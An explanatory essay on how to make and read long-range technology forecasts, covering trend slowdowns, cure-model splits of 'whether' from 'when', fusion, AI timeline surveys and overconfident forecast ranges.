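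Moore's law has slowed in this way. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had doubled about every year since 1959. In the version that became famous, the number doubles every two years. Over 35 years, doubling every year multiplies the number by 34 billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 185,000. The two-year trend later slowed too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range predictions about AI, treats the end of Moore's law as one sign of a wider slowdown, along with sharply slower progress in farm productivity and cancer research.

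A slowdown is hard to foresee from the early data, because a technology approaching a limit can look for a long time like one that has none. Forecasters often model such a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic, in which performance at time t is

L / (1 + a × e^(−bt))

Here L is the upper limit, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. While performance is far below the limit, the formula is almost the same as (L/a) × e^(bt), which is exponential growth. Forecasters can therefore estimate the ratio of L to a from early measurements but learn hardly anything about L itself. When performance has reached 1 percent of the limit, the curve is only about 1 percent below the exponential, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. Forecasters may be able to estimate the limit from physics or engineering, but usually not from the curve so far.

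Progress can also speed up suddenly, as it apparently did at the AI company OpenAI in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone extending the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

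How much faster AI itself is improving is less clear. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now puts the speed-up at 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. Two indexes of model capability show no corresponding break. One reason may be that loss covers only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. There have also been breaks in capability itself. Epoch AI's *Have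 AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and for those three, two separate straight lines fitted better than a single curve.

People also disagree about what caused the break in loss, and a long forecast depends on the answer. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the fast progress may end once the company catches up. If the company has instead become permanently faster at research, the new rate could last. After three years, the two possibilities differ by 0.4 in loss, or about 18 years of progress at the old rate. There have been too few models since February to tell which is right. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes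 partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since the test sample was small.

### Waiting for complements, funding and buyers

A technology can improve on trend and still come into use later than forecast, because its use also depends on other things. A solar module needs a frame, wiring, an inverter to turn its output into mains current, and an installer. Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs have not dropped as fast as module costs in recent years. Suppose that modules make up half the cost of a solar installation today and fall by 10 percent a year in log terms, while the other half falls by 3 percent. After 35 years, modules would cost 3 percent of what they do now, but the whole installation would cost 19 percent. Applying even a perfect forecast of module prices to the whole installation would therefore underestimate its cost by a factor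 of six.

The problem is worse when a technology cannot work until several things are ready, because it has to wait for the slowest. A new aircraft might need a lighter battery, a new kind of motor, a change in safety rules and charging equipment at airports. If each is 80 percent likely to be ready by 2060 and they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is only 41 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, since money and public interest tend to advance all four together, but it cannot exceed 80 percent. A forecaster who studies only the battery will be too optimistic, and the people surveyed about battery-powered aircraft are likely to be battery experts.

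Funding affects how fast costs fall. Under Wright's law, costs fall because cumulative production grows. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. If production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year in log terms. If a government ends a subsidy and each doubling then takes six years, the cost falls by less than 4 percent a year, even though each doubling still cuts it by 20 percent. Forecasting the cost 35 years ahead therefore requires forecasting the decisions of governments and investors, many of whom do not hold their positions yet.

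The forecasts can in turn affect the funding. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021), in *Anticipating the Next Technology*, write that Moore's law drove innovation in computing for decades by giving the industry a target. A company that expects its rivals to double the number of transistors on a chip in two years has a strong reason to do the same. This may have made computing more predictable than most fields, so forecasters should be careful about assuming that a similar trend will hold in an industry where nobody treats it as a target.

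Even after a working product goes on sale, there is a further delay while firms replace equipment and train people, so use lags behind capability in AI as well as in energy. In Gross and colleagues' cases, the median time from market introduction to wide use was 18 years. A forecaster looking five years ahead can often count the factories under construction and the orders already placed, but almost none of the commitments relevant to a 35-year forecast exist yet.

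### Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more general reason to doubt long-range forecasts in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking the view, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that a science of history could predict how societies will develop. An article in Mises Wire, a magazine of the free-market Mises Institute, reduces the argument to three steps:

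1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

The second step matters most. Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could have set out the theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then, not predicted it. A group of scientists or a computer has the same difficulty, because it would have to produce its future results before it produced them.

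*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, quotes the preface, where Popper says that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as they depend on new knowledge. Economists may still predict, for example, what will happen under certain conditions. But technology depends on new knowledge more than almost anything else in history does, so this limit exempts little technology forecasting.

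The better reply to Popper is that a forecaster can predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will do it. She can describe a material that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and estimate the chance that someone makes one by 2060, without knowing what it will contain. If she knew that, she would already have made the discovery. Popper's second premise is convincing about the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out knowing something about their likelihood or effects.

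Farmer and Lafond's back-tests support this reply. Their model contained no information about how engineers would cut costs, but costs usually fell at about the rate it predicted. If new knowledge made the results of research wholly unpredictable, the trends would not have predicted costs this well. Twenty years is shorter than the horizons considered here, but it is long enough that engineers needed many ideas they did not have at the start.

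Kott, Perconti and Leslie studied 120 infantry weapons dating from about 1200 to 2018, from bows through muskets to assault rifles. They combined four properties into one score by raising each to a power and multiplying the results. The powers were 2 for muzzle velocity, 2.35 for effective range, 0.39 for rate of fire and 0.61 for projectile mass. The logarithm of the score rises along a smooth curve for eight centuries, even though the change from bows to firearms required entirely new principles. Under their preferred equation, the score in 2050 should be about 2.8 times its 2018 value.

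The smooth curve is weaker evidence than its eight-century span suggests, because Kott, Perconti and Leslie chose the exponents in the score to make it follow a simple curve. The projectile's energy at the muzzle, a more natural measure, follows no such curve. They guarded against this problem by, for example, fitting the score to the weapons known in 1800 and comparing the forecast with weapons from the following century. But they also tried five curves that fitted the past about equally well and could give different forecasts.

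Very different weapons could also have the same score. If the other properties stayed the same, a rise of 2.8 times could come from 54 percent more range, 66 percent more muzzle velocity, or firing 13 or 14 times as fast. An army choosing a research programme for 2050 would need to know which. This is roughly where Popper's argument still applies, because a forecast of a future technology's capability becomes less useful as a decision depends more on how that technology works.

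The argument also applies more strongly at longer horizons. None of Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies went from invention to wide use in under 20 years, so most of what people will use widely in 2036 probably exists already, at least as a prototype. A technology in wide use in 2061 may depend on something that nobody has thought of yet. Popper also warned that trends, unlike laws of nature, last only as long as the conditions that produce them, and that a centuries-old trend could change within a decade.

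### Risk and uncertainty

All the forecasts above use probabilities, and some economists doubt that probabilities apply so far ahead. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty. People facing a risk can work out the chances, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for either method. John Maynard Keynes similarly argued in 1937 that nobody could calculate a probability for some things, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the date when a new invention would become obsolete.

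Some forecasters respond by limiting how far ahead they look. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when estimating the effects of AI and expressed scepticism about going further. That is reasonable for an economist writing a paper, but someone deciding whether to start work with a lead time of 25 years has to look further ahead.

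The usual reply to Knight, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that people's choices imply probabilities even when they don't state any. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on research that will take 25 years. The results will be worth $40 million if a certain technology arrives after they are ready, and nothing if it arrives before. If the foundation cares only about expected value, it should fund the research when the chance that the technology arrives after the results are ready is above 25 percent. A foundation that turns the project down because the date is unknowable is acting as if the chance were below 25 percent.

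This reply is right that refusing to estimate does not avoid the problem, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because one decision gives only a bound on the implied probability. A foundation that pays for the research might think the chance of late arrival is 30 percent or 95 percent, and one that refuses might have a better use for the money. Some sets of choices do not fit any probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. If they thought red less likely than 50 percent in the second urn, they should prefer the second urn when black wins, but they don't. They are avoiding unknown odds, as Knight's distinction would lead one to expect.

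There is also some evidence that probabilities for unusual events can be informative. Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters gave well-calibrated answers to questions about nuclear proliferation and borders. Knight would probably have called these questions uncertain, because no insurer's table could have supplied the probabilities.

Most technology forecasts fall between Knight's two categories. Farmer and Lafond's 5 percent chance of more expensive solar modules rests on thousands of back-tests, although Farmer and Lafond could not establish that their model was the right one. A 5 percent chance that someone builds a working machine based on undiscovered physics would rest on little more than judgment. Both numbers can be used in the same expected-value calculation, but a single successful experiment could raise the second many times over, while another year of solar prices should hardly change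 the first.

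## How can doubt about what will be developed be separated from doubt about when?

The probability that a technology arrives by year t is

chance of ever × conditional probability of arrival by t

The second factor assumes that someone does develop the technology. Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients. After a cancer treatment, some patients will eventually relapse and others never will, and during a trial nobody can tell which are which. *A Dual Cox Model Theory And Its Applications In Oncology* (2023) traces these "cure models" to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952). In a cure model, the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t is

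S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here p is the share of patients who will eventually relapse, and Sᵤ(t) is the share of that group who have not relapsed by time t. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives p × (1 − Sᵤ(t)), which is the forecasting formula with relapse in place of arrival. A technology that never arrives corresponds to a cured patient. Statisticians call the part that describes whether relapse happens the "incidence" model and the part that describes when it happens the "latency" model, as *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework to utilize multiple survival datasets* (2024) explains.

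In a long trial with hundreds of patients, relapses become rare once nearly everyone who will relapse has done so, and statisticians can estimate p from the level at which the curve flattens. Forecasters have no such curve for a single technology. Even in medicine, according to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), nobody directly observes whether a patient is cured, and the model describes proportions in a population better than it classifies individuals. Forecasters therefore have to use other evidence, such as physics, engineering or the fate of similar projects, to estimate the chance that a particular technology will ever be developed.

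### What a single median can hide

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, gives a technology a 70 percent chance of ever arriving. If it does arrive, she thinks the waiting time is exponential with a median of 20 years. That means that however long people have already waited, there is an even chance that the rest of the wait will be under 20 years. Her probability of arrival within t years is

0.7 × (1 − 2^(−t/20))

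This reaches 50 percent when 2^(−t/20) has fallen to 0.286, after about 36 years. If asked for her median date, Ana will truthfully answer "in 36 years". Ben gives the same answer, but he is certain the technology will come and thinks the waiting time is exponential with a median of 36 years.

| Years from now | Ana: 70% chance of ever, 20-year conditional median | Ben: certain, 36-year median |
|---|---|---|
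| 10 | 21% | 17% |
| 20 | 35% | 32% |
| 36 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 68% | 85% |

Their probabilities never differ by more than four percentage points in the first 40 years, so scoring their early forecasts would hardly distinguish them. But they should act differently. Someone training safety inspectors for the technology will need them only if it arrives. If Ana is right, there is an even chance that the technology, if it arrives at all, will do so within 20 years. Planning for year 36, her overall median, would have the inspectors ready too late in about 70 percent of the cases where it arrives.

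The overall median is also very sensitive to the chance that the technology is ever developed. If Ana kept her conditional timing but raised that chance to 80 percent, her median would be 28 years. At 60 percent it would be 52 years, and at 55 percent 69 years. At 50 percent or below she would have no median date, because the probability of arrival would never pass one half. Two people can therefore publish medians 40 years apart even if they agree on how long the work will take if it succeeds.

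### Learning from years without arrival

If the technology has not arrived after some years, Ana should lower her probability that it ever will. Of 100 technologies for which her probabilities are exactly right, 70 will eventually arrive and 30 never will. After 20 years, half of the 70 have arrived, leaving 35 that are still to come and the 30 that never will. The chance that any one of these 65 will ever arrive is 35 out of 65, or about 54 percent. After 40 years, 17.5 are still to come, so the chance is 17.5 out of 47.5, or about 37 percent.

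This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After s years without arrival, the chance of ever is

0.7 × 2^(−s/20) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(−s/20))

Ana's overall median changes much faster than her estimate of the chance that the technology ever arrives. The median starts at 36 years away, is another 76 years away after 20 years without arrival, and no longer exists after about 24 years. Her median conditional on arrival stays at 20 years throughout. If the waiting time is exponential, experts are right to answer "20 years, if it comes at all" every time, even though repeating "20 years" may make them look dishonest or deluded. They would be wrong to leave out the condition, or to keep it and never lower the chance that the technology arrives.

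Ana also assumed that she knew the rate at which success comes. Forecasters usually don't, so a long wait should change both their estimate of whether the technology will ever arrive and their estimate of when it will arrive if it can. Suppose that, if the technology can arrive, it is equally likely to be an easier kind with a median wait of 10 years or a harder kind with a median of 50. The combined median is again about 20 years. After 20 years without arrival, the chance that it ever arrives has fallen from 70 to 54 percent, as before, but an easier kind would probably have arrived by then. The median remaining wait, if the technology can arrive, has therefore risen from 20 years to about 33. After 40 years, the chance that it ever arrives is 43 percent instead of Ana's 37, because some of the delay she had to count as evidence of impossibility may instead mean that the technology is the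 harder kind.

Calendar years are also a poor measure if hardly anyone was trying. Twenty years of failure is strong evidence if thousands of engineers were working on the problem, but almost no evidence if three people were working on it part-time.

### Fusion power

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the Sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would learn to release this energy in a controlled way within two decades. An old joke about the field is that fusion is always 30 years away, and more than 70 years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

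If Ana had made her forecast in 1955, the formula would now give about a 17 percent chance that fusion power ever arrives. That is probably far too low, because the formula ignores everything about those 70 years except that fusion power did not arrive. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced a fusion reaction that released about 3.15 megajoules of energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was a long way from a power station, but researchers had failed for decades to get more energy out of a reaction than the laser light put in. ITER, a much larger international experiment under construction in France, is due in 2039 to start running on the fuel mixture a power plant would use, under a schedule revised in 2024. Private companies have announced much earlier dates for their own machines.

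Doubts about fusion power depend on what the term means. The sun and the hydrogen bomb show that fusion releases energy. A plant that produces more electricity than it consumes seems likely to be built eventually, and most of the doubt is about when. It is much less clear whether fusion will ever provide a large share of the world's electricity, because it would have to compete on cost with solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and ordinary nuclear reactors. If those keep getting cheaper while fusion research goes well, the chance that fusion power ever becomes widespread could fall, while the forecast date, assuming it does, moves closer. A single median date would combine the two changes and might not move at all.

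### Several routes to one goal

A government that wants cheap, clean electricity does not need fusion in particular. When several routes lead to the same goal, the first to succeed sets the date. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one has succeeded by year t is

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × (1 − P₃) …

where each P is one route's own probability of success by t, from the formula at the start.

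Suppose a goal can be reached by three independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of ever succeeding. If a route does succeed, the wait is exponentially distributed with a median of 20 years. No single route is ever more likely than not to have succeeded. By year 20, each has a 25 percent chance of having succeeded, but the chance that at least one has is 58 percent, and the median date for the goal is only 15 years away. The chance that the goal is ever reached is 87.5 percent, while each route has only a 29 percent chance of getting there first. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that the goal will be reached and have little idea how. If one route then turns out to be a dead end, its specialists' work on it won't help reach the goal, but the median date for the goal moves only from 15 years away to 25.

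A goal that can be reached by any of several routes is more likely to be achieved than any one of them is to work, so a forecaster who talks only to specialists in one route will be too pessimistic about the goal. The reverse is true of a goal that needs several complementary technologies. Routes are seldom fully independent, though. Suppose each of three routes has a 50 percent chance of ever working. If all three need the same material or the same public money, they may fail together. If either all succeed or none does, the chance of ever reaching the goal is still only 50 percent. The first route to succeed may also draw funding away from the others, so that a route which would have worked in another ten years never does.

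AI research was in this position in October 2013, when five people met to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow there, and Muehlhauser, who later reviewed long-range forecasts, was its executive director. The others were Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They disagreed about, among other things, how much hard theory to attempt early.

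They also disagreed about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. In the edited transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky said of them, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then pointed to deep belief networks, a type popular at the time, as something different, and Steinhardt called them new branding for the same thing. Yudkowsky associated neural networks with an older enthusiasm for systems that nobody understood, and he thought researchers had come to prefer methods whose inner workings they could inspect. Steinhardt agreed that researchers had this preference.

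Muehlhauser also guessed that the easiest and fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He contrasted this with the kind of system people would design from scratch if they put safety first.

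Steinhardt was right about neural networks, which are now the basis of all the leading AI systems. But deep belief networks soon fell out of use, so correctly predicting the success of neural networks would not have identified which kind would succeed. Muehlhauser was right that the fastest progress would come from machine learning that nobody had designed for safety from the start. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes progress to four things: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. At the centre of this assembly of methods is one general network that does many kinds of work. Some would still call the assembly a kluge, but Muehlhauser's phrase suggests a collection of narrow programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*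 describes chatbots that supplied short pieces of code from 2023 and agents that could write and edit whole files from 2025. Developers built the agents from the chatbots and did not have to start again with a new kind of system.

Someone in 2013 could have given a sensible timeline for human-level AI by spreading probability over several routes, without settling the argument about neural networks. But anyone choosing what to research needed a view about the route, so two researchers with the same timeline could have spent the next decade on different mathematics. In MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt thinks logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, while Yudkowsky thinks a safe AI will need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent statement of its goals.

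Knowing how a technology will develop doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of when, either. By early 2025 few people doubted that the next advances in AI would come from large neural networks, yet Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated progress over the following 18 months. Todd had correctly named all four drivers of that progress and still underestimated it.

### How the definition moves the date

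Changing the description of a technology often changes its forecast date by more than any new evidence would. For example, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought it 50 percent likely that within 25 years AI could automate 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do. For 99 percent of tasks, the median was 50 years.

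That difference makes sense, since the last tasks are presumably the hardest. A much larger one in a later survey is harder to explain. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked different groups about two very similar events:

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
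|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% likely by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% likely by | 2047 | 2116 |

In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

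Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned "occupations", or imagined firms actually replacing their staff despite the instruction.

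Doubt about whether the technology will ever come does not explain the gap between tasks and occupations well, even though the assumption about disruption removes some of that doubt. If Ana lowered her probability that the technology ever comes from 100 to 55 percent, her median wait would become about three and a half times as long, rising from 20 years to 69. Her wait until arrival is 10 percent likely would less than double, from about three years to about six. In the survey, both waits are between three and four times as long for occupations as for tasks. Researchers seem to have imagined a slower process for occupations from the beginning, perhaps because they were thinking of robots or real workplaces.

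The survey could not directly measure the chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever be developed. Each person supplied three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always eventually reaches 100 percent. If Ana had answered, her 30 percent chance of "never" would have become a long tail of very late dates. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when people gave a year for each of several probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for each of several years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

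Later accounts can omit the original definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and a long gap would be unsurprising under it.

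These answers are from 2023 and should not serve as a current forecast. The 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, in a reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

In a more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether and when AGI would be developed. A panel answered in April and May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the probability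 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the date if they did.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would be developed before 2100. Assuming it is, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early because it leaves out the condition "if it happens before 2100".

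### Capability and effects

Both surveys ask what machines will be able to do, rather than when they will change the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capability will. They expect capability to keep improving quickly, and they criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

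Their main example is medicine. Many people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and sceptics reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point and ask whether testing could also become faster, for instance through computer simulation or different regulation. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten. If AI cuts discovery to one year, patients get the drug after 11 years instead of 15. Halving the testing time as well brings that down to six. A forecaster who looked only at discovery would see a fivefold improvement and overlook testing, which takes up ten of the remaining 11 years.

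A slow effect can still be large. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, both of which transformed society. The best objection to their position is that capability and delay are connected. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten the later steps by designing better trials, advising the regulator and persuading the public. If so, it would be a mistake to add a fixed delay of 18 years, the historical median from market to wide use, to every date for advanced AI. But the argument needs evidence about each step, because some steps, such as waiting five years to see whether a drug harms people, don't depend much on intelligence.

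Large effects can also come before the capability people are waiting for. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 70 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, but their answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by then. They evidently expect systems that fall short of AGI to change a great deal, so people planning for large effects should not treat the date of AGI as the earliest date those effects could occur.

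Whether AI counts as having a capability also depends on the test. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. AI may therefore pass one test of whether it can do research years before it passes another.

### Splitting a forecast

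The following steps work for most long-range technology forecasts. The example is fusion, and the numbers are invented.

1. Describe an event that a stranger could check, including whether it concerns a prototype, a product or wide use. "Fusion power works" becomes "a fusion plant has sold electricity to a public grid for a full year".
2. Choose a distant cut-off, such as 2150, so that "ever" has a meaning, and estimate the chance that the event happens by then. Do this before thinking about dates. Say 80 percent.
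3. Assume that it does happen before the cut-off, and give the dates by which it is 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Say 2036, 2055 and 2100.
4. Multiply. The chance by 2055 is 40 percent and the chance by 2100 is 72 percent. If either looks wrong as a bet, find out which part is responsible and change that one.
5. Ask whether the decision depends on this technology or on a goal that others could also reach. A city that only wants clean electricity by 2055 should combine fusion's 40 percent with the chances of the other routes, allowing for obstacles they share.
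6. If the decision depends on an effect, estimate the further delay and the chance that the effect never follows. A plant that sells electricity at ten times the market price would satisfy step 1 and cut almost no emissions.
7. Write down in advance which news would change which part. A five-year funding gap should mostly move the dates, while proof that no affordable material can survive inside the reactor should mostly lower the chance of ever.

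## How wide should the range of dates be?

Anyone who gives 10, 50 and 90 percent dates for a technology has to decide how far apart to put them. Researchers who have compared people's ranges with what happened have usually found the ranges too narrow. The best evidence comes from subjects where the outcomes are already known.

### Ranges that missed

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested forecasts of energy technology costs from expert surveys and from four statistical models. The models project costs from either the date or the total capacity installed so far. The team ran the models from various past years, then checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. Six technologies had enough data for the comparison.

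The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Yet when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower.

In five of the six technologies, costs also fell faster than either method's median forecast. That alone is weak evidence of a general bias, because six independent, unbiased forecasts would include at least five that were too high about 11 percent of the time, and these six were not independent. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the team, cautions in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. But a range should also allow for errors that affect a whole group at once. Meng and colleagues think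 this error probably came from policies and market forces that changed the entire energy sector.

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading experts. The experts gave a median forecast of wind power costs and a low forecast, which they thought costs had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. Within five years, actual costs were below even the low forecasts, according to Berkeley Lab, the American research laboratory that ran the survey.

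In a second survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost half as much as the first group had predicted. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* gives their new low forecasts, which are 54 to 64 percent below 2019 costs. These are only about 30 percent below the new medians for 2050, but the medians had dropped by 50 percent in the five years between the surveys. If the medians drop that much again in the next five years, the new ranges will have been too narrow. A drop that large may not recur, since Berkeley Lab estimates that onshore wind had recently been getting cheaper at two to four times its long-term rate for each doubling of capacity.

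People are overconfident about many things besides technology. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, asked finance executives at American companies to give 80 percent intervals for the stock market's return over the next year. Only 36 percent of the more than 13,000 intervals they collected over ten years contained the actual return.

If errors follow a bell curve, intervals that contain 36 percent of outcomes need to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80 percent. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is 24 years away, with an 80 percent interval from 16 to 36 years. If she is as overconfident as the executives, and the bell curve applies to the logarithm of the wait, her interval should run from about 8 to 73 years. This is only an illustration, because stock returns are notoriously hard to predict, and Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters were well calibrated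 on questions up to 25 years ahead.

Experts may do better on questions about something they know well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast the technology's cost will fall. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

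The choice of model adds further uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that several defensible models gave very different cost projections even with the same assumed rate of learning. A range calculated from one model does not account for the chance that another model is right.

### Ord's case for wide ranges

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, Toby Ord argues for a wide range of dates for the arrival of advanced AI, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone who chooses a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that equally informed people are right and she is wrong. Second, most of these people already have wide distributions themselves.

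Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and is known for expecting advanced AI soon. At the time, Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

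Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. His threshold is transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (had aims that conflicted with people's). AI could reach Kokotajlo's threshold years before it reached Ord's, so disagreement does not explain the whole eight-year gap between their medians. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80 percent interval was at least 50 years wide.

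Disagreement between forecasters can widen the range of dates considerably. In an invented example, three forecasts give median waits of 4, 12 and 36 years. Each has an 80 percent interval from a third of the median to three times the median, so the latest date is nine times as far away as the earliest. Someone who trusts all three equally should average their probabilities for each date. Her median is 12 years, but her 80 percent interval runs from about 2.4 years to 61, a factor of about 25. If we measure spread by the variance of the logarithm of the wait, slightly more than half of hers comes from the differences between the three central estimates, and the rest is the average of the forecasters' own variances.

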